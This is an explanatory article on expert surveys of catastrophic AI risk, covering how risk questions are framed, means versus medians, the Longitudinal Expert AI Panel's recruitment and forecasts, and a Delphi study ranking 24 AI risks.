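# Expert surveys of AI risk: what they find, how they are made, and how they inform governance

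## What surveys of AI risk ask, and of whom

In expert surveys of AI risk, people with relevant knowledge estimate numerically how likely various harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are and how bad they would be. These surveys are a form of what risk analysts call expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements from people who know something about the subject. Since 2022 several research groups have used it on AI, partly to help governments decide which risks to attend to first.

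Two estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, both published in 2026, seem hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists on its panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, on average, over the five years to late 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on another panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The 21.5% figure is about 270 times the first of these forecasts and about 20 times the second. A minister who read only one of these documents would get a very different idea of the next five years depending on which one it was.

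The panels were answering different questions, though, and the differences are easy to miss in a headline.

### Why ask experts at all

Forecasters can estimate harms that happen often from past data, without a survey. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) wrote *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* for people who judge whether a plant pest will reach the EU. It states the usual rule, which is to calculate a probability from reliable data on how often similar things happened before, and to use expert judgement if there are no such data. Such data exist for some AI-related harms. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation recorded $10.3 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a forecaster who wants a figure for 2028 can at least start by extrapolating from those.

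No such line exists for an AI-driven event that kills a million people, because there are no past cases to count. If a government waited for such cases before acting, it would act too late.

Other fields have faced this problem for decades. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and sea-level rise, describes scarce data and untested models as normal in work on rare disasters, from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. It states that measuring expert uncertainty has been a cornerstone of risk analysis for over 50 years, and warns against returning to the 1960s practice of relying on informal discussion among experts. Comparing structured surveys with informal discussion seems right for AI too. Officials will act on somebody's guess about catastrophic risk whether or not anyone runs a survey, and a survey at least puts the guesses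 on record in a form that others can criticise.

The numbers are still guesses. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* describes such probabilities as experts' personal degrees of belief rather than historical frequencies, and Saeri and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe over five years does not mean that catastrophe occurred in 21.5% of comparable past periods.

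### The parts of a risk question

EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists a well-defined question among the steps that every elicitation method requires. A question about AI risk has to specify at least the harm and its threshold, the period, the assumed conditions, and what counts as caused by AI.

A hypothetical survey question is, "What is the probability that, between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030, an AI system causes a blackout that kills at least 1,000 people?"

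Raising the threshold to 100,000 deaths should lower the answer, since every blackout that kills 100,000 people also kills 1,000. Adding "or does at least $10 billion in damage" should raise it, perhaps by a lot, because a long power cut in a rich region can do great economic damage while killing few people. When a risk question joins thresholds with "or", an event needs to meet only one of them, so a reader who remembers only the deaths will misread the answer.

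The period affects answers more mechanically. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of such a blackout is 1% in every year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one over n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% by the end of 2030, 22% by the end of 2050 and 53% by the end of 2100. All three numbers follow from the same opinion about blackouts. Respondents rarely expect a constant yearly risk from a technology changing this fast, so nobody can safely use the formula to convert a forecast for 2100 into one for 2030.

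Adding an assumption to the question, such as "if AI progress is rapid", makes the answer a conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the supposition that something else happens. A respondent might say 10% if progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't. If she also thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. A newspaper that printed "expert sees 10% chance of deadly AI blackout" would have overstated her view more than threefold. Assumptions about policy have the same effect. For example, a forecast might assume that governments do nothing new, which the respondent may not expect.

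Causation is the hardest part to define. If an AI system that controls the grid malfunctions, most people would agree that AI caused the blackout. But if a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write a convincing email, steals an engineer's password with that email, and then shuts the grid down by hand, the answer may depend on whether the gang would have managed without the chatbot. Two people can therefore agree on everything that will happen in the next thirty years and still give different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and its forecasters still disagreed about what the category left out. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without AI. Others disagreed and treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

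Forecasting researchers try to close such gaps with resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for judging whether a forecast was right or wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that these rules are needed because an ambiguous question lets forecasters with opposite views each claim afterwards to have been right. Even carefully drafted questions can fail, and the same team dropped one about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents had misread it.

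*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, separates three similar questions: how likely rapid AI progress is, how likely it is that a panel of experts in 2030 will judge progress to have been rapid, and what percentage of those experts will say so. The LEAP researchers had asked for the percentage but at first described the answers as a probability, wording they later corrected. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely might still expect, as a best guess, that only a tenth of the experts will say it happened.

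Strict criteria can exclude harms that are hard to define. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute recounts that he and his colleagues wanted their definition of existential catastrophe to include an "unrecoverable dystopia" but, after interviewing experts, struggled to write satisfactory criteria for it. Deaths are much easier to count. Saeri and colleagues instead kept harms such as global democratic collapse on their scale, although nobody can say precisely when that threshold has been crossed. Neither approach is obviously wrong, but readers should know which one a survey uses, because they may otherwise assume that experts dismissed a danger that was left out only because it was hard to define.

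The opening figures seem to conflict less once their definitions and assumptions are compared. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or about 800 million people. An AI-driven market crash that killed nobody could meet the first definition but not the second. The estimates cover roughly the same period, but the 21.5% assumes that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, while the 0.08% and the 1% assume particular speeds of AI progress.

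### Who answers

Almost anyone with a relevant job could count as an "expert on AI risk," so what researchers can learn from a survey depends largely on whom they recruit.

Most of the older surveys questioned AI researchers, usually found through the author lists of big machine-learning conferences. These researchers know what current methods can do and which obstacles seem close to being overcome, but they may not be good at forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of this kind, acknowledges this doubt. It cites a long study that found political experts worse at prediction than crude statistical extrapolation, and adds that AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which look harder to foresee than elections. It replies that progress over longer periods has been surprisingly regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and that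 AI experts could use similar trends in their own field. This is a fair defence of their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker one of their forecasts of how many people will die, because knowing how to train a model gives a researcher little insight into how a hospital or a grid operator copes when the model fails.

Risk and policy specialists are supposed to fill that gap. They study particular routes to harm, the safeguards against them and the institutions responsible. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because distinguishing 24 kinds of AI risk takes knowledge that generalists lack. They concede that specialists may be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities may not match how often such events happen, and that those who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. People also often choose to study a danger because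 they already think it is serious.

Economists may know more than either of these groups about how quickly new technology spreads through firms and what it costs to adopt. This matters for risk because a system that never leaves the laboratory has fewer ways to hurt people. Murphy and colleagues recruited economists alongside computer scientists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and said that earlier surveys had not covered all four groups together. Some company staff have the advantage of working with models before the public sees them, but their employers have an interest in the answers.

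Superforecasters know less about AI than any of these people, but there is better evidence that they can forecast. The label covers people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, plus others whom the company Good Judgment Inc. added later for high accuracy on its public forecasting site. Their habit of asking how often similar things have happened before serves them well on elections and wars. But they earned their record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and it is unclear how far it carries over to an unprecedented technology decades ahead. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute described experts and superforecasters as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge" about humanity's future, which doesn't settle which group has the better claim.

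Members of the public know how they and the people around them use AI at work and at home, and what risks they would tolerate. Their estimates of the odds of a global catastrophe are useful mainly as a measure of public opinion. How respondents are recruited matters even for that purpose. Murphy and colleagues drew their public sample largely from especially engaged participants in earlier studies, then reweighted the answers to match the US population.

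### The middle person and the average

Suppose five people answer the blackout question with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 11.3%, which is well above four of the five answers.

If the most worried respondent changes her answer from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 19.3% and the median stays at 1%. The median limits the influence of a crank or a typing error, but it would equally limit the influence of the only respondent who understood the problem. The difference between the mean and the median is large for rare catastrophes, because answers cannot go below zero but can go far above it.

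Medians also may not add up to 100% when respondents divide their probability among several scenarios. For example, if three respondents each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. Means always add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues, who usually report medians, use means for such questions.

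The common phrase "the median expert" therefore refers to a position in a ranking, which a different person may hold on every question. The difference between means and medians also matters for the opening puzzle, where the 21.5% is a mean and the 0.08% and the 1% are medians.

### Ratings and probabilities

Many surveys have respondents answer in words or points on a scale instead of giving a probability. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues used both formats in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The AI researchers they surveyed gave the percentage chance of extremely bad outcomes and also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved, with options including "substantial" and "extreme".

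Ratings and probabilities are hard to convert into each other. One respondent may call a 2% chance of disaster an "extreme" concern because so much is at stake, while another reserves "extreme" for things that will probably happen. The step from "moderate" to "substantial" may also not be as large as the step from "substantial" to "extreme". Researchers can score a probability against the outcome if the event is well defined, but no later event can prove a rating wrong. Ratings are still useful for questions that no event would settle, such as who bears responsibility for a risk.

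Some designs mix the two. Saeri and colleagues had each expert distribute 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), so their results include both a mean severity and a probability of catastrophe. Experts with the same mean severity can give different probabilities of catastrophe. An expert who puts 80 points on level 3 and 20 on level 5 has a mean severity of 3.4, as does one who puts 60 on level 3 and 40 on level 4, but the first gives catastrophe a 20% probability and the second gives it zero.

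For quantities such as money lost, forecasters often give a range instead. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, an expert typically gives three values, which she thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The distance between the lowest and highest values shows how unsure she is, which a single number would not show.

### Five designs

Researchers collect judgments about AI risk in five main ways. In a standing panel, the same people answer questions repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. A large questionnaire goes out once to hundreds or thousands of people, who answer separately without seeing one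 another's reasoning. In a tournament, forecasters compete. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one in which 169 forecasters moved through four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In a step-by-step estimate, researchers break one route to harm into a chain of events, ask for the probability of each event given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities.

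## LEAP: a standing panel that forecasts checkable events

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. About once a month it sends the same people five or six forecasting questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP is the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Most of its questions are about outcomes that can later be checked, such as how much US electricity AI uses. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The forecasts of 0.08% and 1% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 come from that wave.

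### Who is on the panel

By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had also taken part. Fewer people answer any single wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

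The researchers wanted the experts policymakers were most likely to consult, so they looked for prominence in AI generally and did not require knowledge of risk. They found computer scientists through citation counts within several age bands and through the top-rated papers at leading conferences. They drew economists from the most-cited authors on AI and technology, conferences on the economics of AI, and a standing panel of well-known US economists. For industry, they looked for people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at heavily funded AI companies. For policy, they invited research staff at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI. Invitees could also recommend others, which added 172 names.

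When too few people replied, the researchers extended their original lists. Murphy and colleagues give these counts, from which the last column follows:

| Group | Initial list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

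Overall, about 7% of the people on the extended lists took part, and policy specialists were three times as likely to do so as industry staff. The participants in the table add up to 280, 59 short of 339. People who joined on someone's recommendation may explain part of the gap. The institute also invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 joined. For the public sample, it first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies. It then invited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because too few from either group had responded.

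The 7% response rate could skew the results if the people who responded think differently from those who didn't. Respondents and invitees looked similar in experience and academic standing. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. But the groups differed in ways that could matter a lot for questions about risk. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to wherever they do the most good and has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees.

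The researchers admit that they defined ties to effective altruism broadly. They counted anyone whose employer had taken money from the movement, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or global catastrophic risk, whatever that person thought of the movement.

To correct for these differences, the researchers weight the answers. Suppose that 28 out of 100 respondents have ties to effective altruism and give some catastrophe an average probability of 10%, while the other 72 give it 2%. The plain average is 4.2%. To match a population in which only 14 in 100 have such ties, the researchers would count each of the 28 as half a person and each of the others as about 1.2 people, and the average would fall to 3.1%. LEAP uses a method called raking, which adjusts for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample roughly matches the invitees on age, gender, continent, education,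 years of experience, work at a top laboratory and ties to effective altruism. The researchers also give the four professions equal weight. In the first wave, weighting brought the share with ties to effective altruism down to 12% and the share from top laboratories up to 16%.

Murphy and colleagues found that the weights made no substantial difference to their results. That is reassuring about the first three waves, which mostly concerned what AI will be able to do and who will use it, but less so about Wave 9. People who work on catastrophic risk are more likely to disagree with other experts on questions about catastrophe than on questions about electricity. Weighting also can't correct the results if the laboratory employees who accept the invitation think differently from the colleagues who ignore it.

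A panellist's profession seems to matter little for forecasts of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch announcement, reports statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, and chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are enthusiastic. However, with 60 to 120 people in each group, moderate differences could go undetected.

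### How panellists answer

Each question comes with background information, resolution criteria and, where possible, past data. This helps panellists who don't follow the subject closely, but an error in the data can affect the whole panel. In one early wave, panellists forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI. They saw a starting figure of 2%, taken from a draft of an economics paper. A later version of the paper implied about 4.1%, so anyone who forecast by multiplying the starting figure would have started from about half the revised figure.

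The experts' median low, middle and high values for 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. Across all the questions that asked for a range, about half of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half from disagreement between experts.

That disagreement can be very wide. The experts were asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Their median probability was 60%, but a quarter of them put it above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The forecasts behind Wave 9's medians probably have a similar spread.

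Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations are often more useful than the numbers because they show what people were thinking of. Experts averaged 92 words per explanation. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29. These times are probably too low, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. Panellists can also win prizes for good written reasons and for accuracy, under scoring rules meant to reward honest answers.

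Busy experts are hard to keep on a panel. The number who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only by another 4% between the second and third.

### Major harm events

In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

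The death threshold is much lower than the financial one. Fifty deaths is roughly the toll of one bad train crash. To reach $100 billion, a single event would have to do nearly five times as much damage as all the cybercrime that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Much of the 62% therefore probably comes from the chance of reaching the death threshold. The forecast also covers more than 24 years, during which AI will spread into hospitals, vehicles, weapons and power grids, so the figure seems less alarming than it first appears and, if anything, surprisingly low.

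Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs at all, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives unconditional chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the experts' unconditional forecasts.

Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common answers. A government that took this ordering seriously would worry at least as much about a badly tested control system at a water company as about a terrorist using AI.

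### Why the public's forecasts differ

The public gave a major harm event about half the probability that the experts did, yet it was less optimistic about AI's effects overall. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public. Among experts, 58.3% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% thought so and 39% expected people to get worse.

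So the public expects less good from AI than experts do and also gives a lower chance of a disaster. These views are consistent if the public expects AI to have less effect overall, since it would then have fewer chances to kill 50 people. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in only 21%. For instance, the median expert thought that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the public said 12%.

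Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, though it might explain some of it, since people who earn $8 for a survey have little reason to think hard. To test this, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

In Wave 8, similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A smaller share of superforecasters (50.9%) thought so.

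Because LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, it can also show whether they change their minds. In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed (7.18 to 7.25). If expected impact drives the forecasts of harm, the experts' 62% may rise in later waves, with the public trailing.

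### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

For the largest harms, the institute asked panellists for forecasts conditional on each of two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the first wave's version, it writes good literature reviews, handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and makes songs that listeners rate as highly as a record label's. Some homes have a robot that can slowly make coffee. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. It writes prize-winning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures by itself.

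Both scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, not how many people use it. A forecaster can accept the rapid scenario and still expect regulators to keep AI out of hospitals and power stations.

These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
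|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline was a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That matches the ratios for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The 2030 ratio deserves some caution because it compares two tiny numbers, so a small change in the forecasts can change it a lot. If the median expert had said 0.2% instead of 0.08% under slow progress, the 2030 ratio would also have been 5.

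Even the "fivefold" figure can mislead, because it divides one median by another. If three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 2% under slow progress, and at 5%, 2% and 6% respectively under rapid progress, the median rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%. But the experts' individual estimates rise 50-fold, twofold and threefold, so the median increase is only threefold. The difference in percentage points is at least as useful to a policymaker, and it grows steadily with the time horizon.

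More seriously, the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra risk rapid progress would *cause*, because a person who hears that progress was rapid also learns something about the rest of the world. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if rivalry between great powers is intense and 1% if it is mild, however fast AI improves. She thinks the two levels of rivalry are equally likely. She also thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance under intense rivalry, because governments pour money into AI, and a 10% chance under mild rivalry. If she then learns that progress was rapid, she will conclude that rivalry was probably intense. She will put the chance of catastrophe at 8.5%, about twice the 4.2% she would give if progress wasn't rapid, even though she thinks speed has no effect on the risk.

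LEAP's cybercrime forecasts may contain an example of this. The median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI progress after 2026 can't affect that year's losses, and nearly half of 2026 was over when the experts answered. They seem to have treated the assumed pace of progress partly as a clue to how powerful AI already was.

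In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists alike said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They think speed itself adds risk, but the table doesn't show how much they think it adds. A minister who wanted to know what a slowdown would achieve would need to ask the experts what would happen if something specific, such as a treaty, slowed AI down and everything else stayed the same.

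Forecasters also disagreed about whether any AI disaster would reach the question's threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before the death toll got that high.

The institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause, and calculated what share of each respondent's total risk this century came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. Under slow progress, an AI risk of 2% and an AI share of 30% imply a total of nearly 7%, again leaving about 5 points. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that experts expect rapid AI progress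 to add to the total risk without changing the other risks much on balance. This is a little surprising, because people often suggest that advanced AI would either cure pandemics or help someone start one. Forecasters may expect the two effects to roughly cancel out.

### Authoritarianism, cybercrime and restricted releases

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to be roughly the same in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that it would reach four or more, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. Reaching four would mean that at least two of the other eight countries (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) had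 stopped being democracies.

This forecast is startling, and in some ways more useful to a government than the catastrophe numbers, because the harm is gradual enough to track each year. Panellists who gave high counts argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also argued that rapid progress widens the range of political outcomes and that most of the added probability falls on less democratic ones, an argument that would apply to almost any major upheaval.

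On cybercrime, the median expert forecast $46 billion in reported losses for 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, under rapid progress. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach $93 billion or more. They mostly blamed deception that uses deepfakes, automated victim selection and personalised messages. Experts with high forecasts thought that AI helps attackers more than defenders, partly because organisations keep running old software.

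Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The median expert expects slower growth than that, even in a world where AI outperforms the best humans at everything. The experts may think the recent growth was exceptional, or that better defences are coming. They may also have anchored on the latest figure and adjusted it upward cautiously.

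Wave 9's one question about government action was when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. Those who expected early action took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Sceptics replied that governments don't need to act while companies restrain themselves, and that they usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

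On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The ruling follows the criteria, and changing them afterwards would have been worse. But many people who read "a major government restricts an AI model" would have thought of an order very like this one. The 50% forecast covers only one particular legal act, and governments can intervene in many other ways.

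### Benefits under the same scenarios

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's possible benefits under similar slow and rapid scenarios. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. The forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress.

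A forecaster can expect both a life expectancy of 95 and a 10% chance of catastrophe without contradicting herself. The 95 is her median, which a 10% chance of disaster hardly changes. The Wave 10 figures therefore don't summarize what life would be like on average in a world of rapid progress.

The two waves can be roughly compared in terms of lives. Eight extra percentage points of risk, for an event that kills at least 800 million people, amount to at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 55 years to offset that. This leaves out every other benefit, including ten more years of life for Americans, and it assumes that rapid progress causes the whole difference in both waves. The comparison still shows why people who agree about all of LEAP's medians can disagree about whether to hurry, since much depends on how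 they weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a likely and very large gain.

Some of the panel's worries in Wave 10 were about harms other than deaths. Panellists thought the gains from AI would go disproportionately to rich countries and rich people. The median expert expected rapid progress to bring advanced economies 5% annual growth in 2050, against about 2% in the past two decades, but expected developing economies to stay close to the 6% they had in the 2000s. Some argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off the way poor countries have usually grown. Forecasters also expected average life satisfaction worldwide to barely change, and a few feared that people would lose their sense of purpose.

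### The disputed 23% figure

The institute published LEAP's first results on 10 November 2025. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. These results seemed to show how likely rapid progress is, which someone who wanted a single number for AI risk would need to know.

Four days later, Bouchard (2025) challenged these figures on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. Bouchard pointed out that the panellists had predicted how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

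The gap between the two can be large. Let *p* be the chance that an expert gives to rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of panellists she expects to say "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to say so even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If she trusts the panel completely, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so an answer of 23% means *p* is 23%. If she thinks 90% would recognise rapid progress (*a*) but 20% would report it even if it hadn't happened (*b*), the same answer means *p* is about 4%. If she expects the panel to be stubbornly sceptical, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 5%, it means *p* is about 33%.

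All this assumes that panellists worked out an average. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal notes that the best answer depends on the scoring rule and doubts that anyone did such calculations in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it, so many members of the public surely did too.

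The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid", and a vote of the panel settles the matter so that forecasts can be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that asking about other people's views is useful precisely when a respondent is too stubborn to change his own. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the survey left out the simple question. LEAP could have asked each expert for the chance of rapid progress and then added a scoreable question about the panel, as titotal suggested. The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected both the paper and its forum post. It maintained that the mistake affected none of its main findings, and titotal agreed that it concerned only one question out of 18.

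Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, and that having nothing lower to choose might have raised respondents' expectations. Connacher Murphy, another researcher, replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On software, later evidence supports Murphy. Wave 8's summary cites a May 2026 test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Bouchard's doubts about household robots have held up better. Only giving half the panel a different set of scenarios would properly test whether the originals biased people.

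Readers of Wave 9 therefore can't use the 23% to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one. Even if it were a true probability, they would also need a risk figure for the moderate scenario. The average expert's answers leave 49% for that scenario, but the headline results on catastrophe include no figure for it. If the moderate risk by 2100 were between the slow 2% and the rapid 10%, the combined risk would be between 3.8% and 7.8%.

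The 23% may also be too high as an estimate of the chance that the rapid scenario literally happens. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, for a system that need not do any physical work. The rapid scenario requires more than that, and nine years earlier. The comparison is loose, because the 23% is a mean and the others are medians, and because a world can be closest to the rapid scenario without matching it in full. But if an expert meant both estimates literally, they would be hard to reconcile.

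Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made the one other public complaint about the institute's summaries. It objected that the blog post on Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment supplies LEAP's superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation. Still, both disputes arose because a short public statement went further than the survey could support, and most people who quote LEAP have probably read only the short version.

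## The Delphi study that ranked 24 AI risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, including how severe the harm would be, who was most exposed and who ought to act. They wanted to compare the risks with one another, and published the ranking in June 2026. In LEAP's ninth wave, by contrast, experts mostly forecast harm from AI as a whole, which doesn't help a regulator decide whether to prioritize, say, bioweapons or job losses.

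### The panel and its three rounds

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave their ratings and could explain them in writing. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to the most senior person, which is a danger in committees. They may still move towards the group's answer because they can see it. The researchers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had reconsidered it and was satisfied, or had clicked past it. However, the written comments show that some experts changed their minds for stated reasons and that others knowingly stayed in the minority.

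To recruit the panel, Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database (conference attendees, authors and referrals), asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. The first two methods reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) took part, a response rate nearly three times LEAP's. The response rate for the form and the networks, which brought in the other 109 people (40% of the panel), can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

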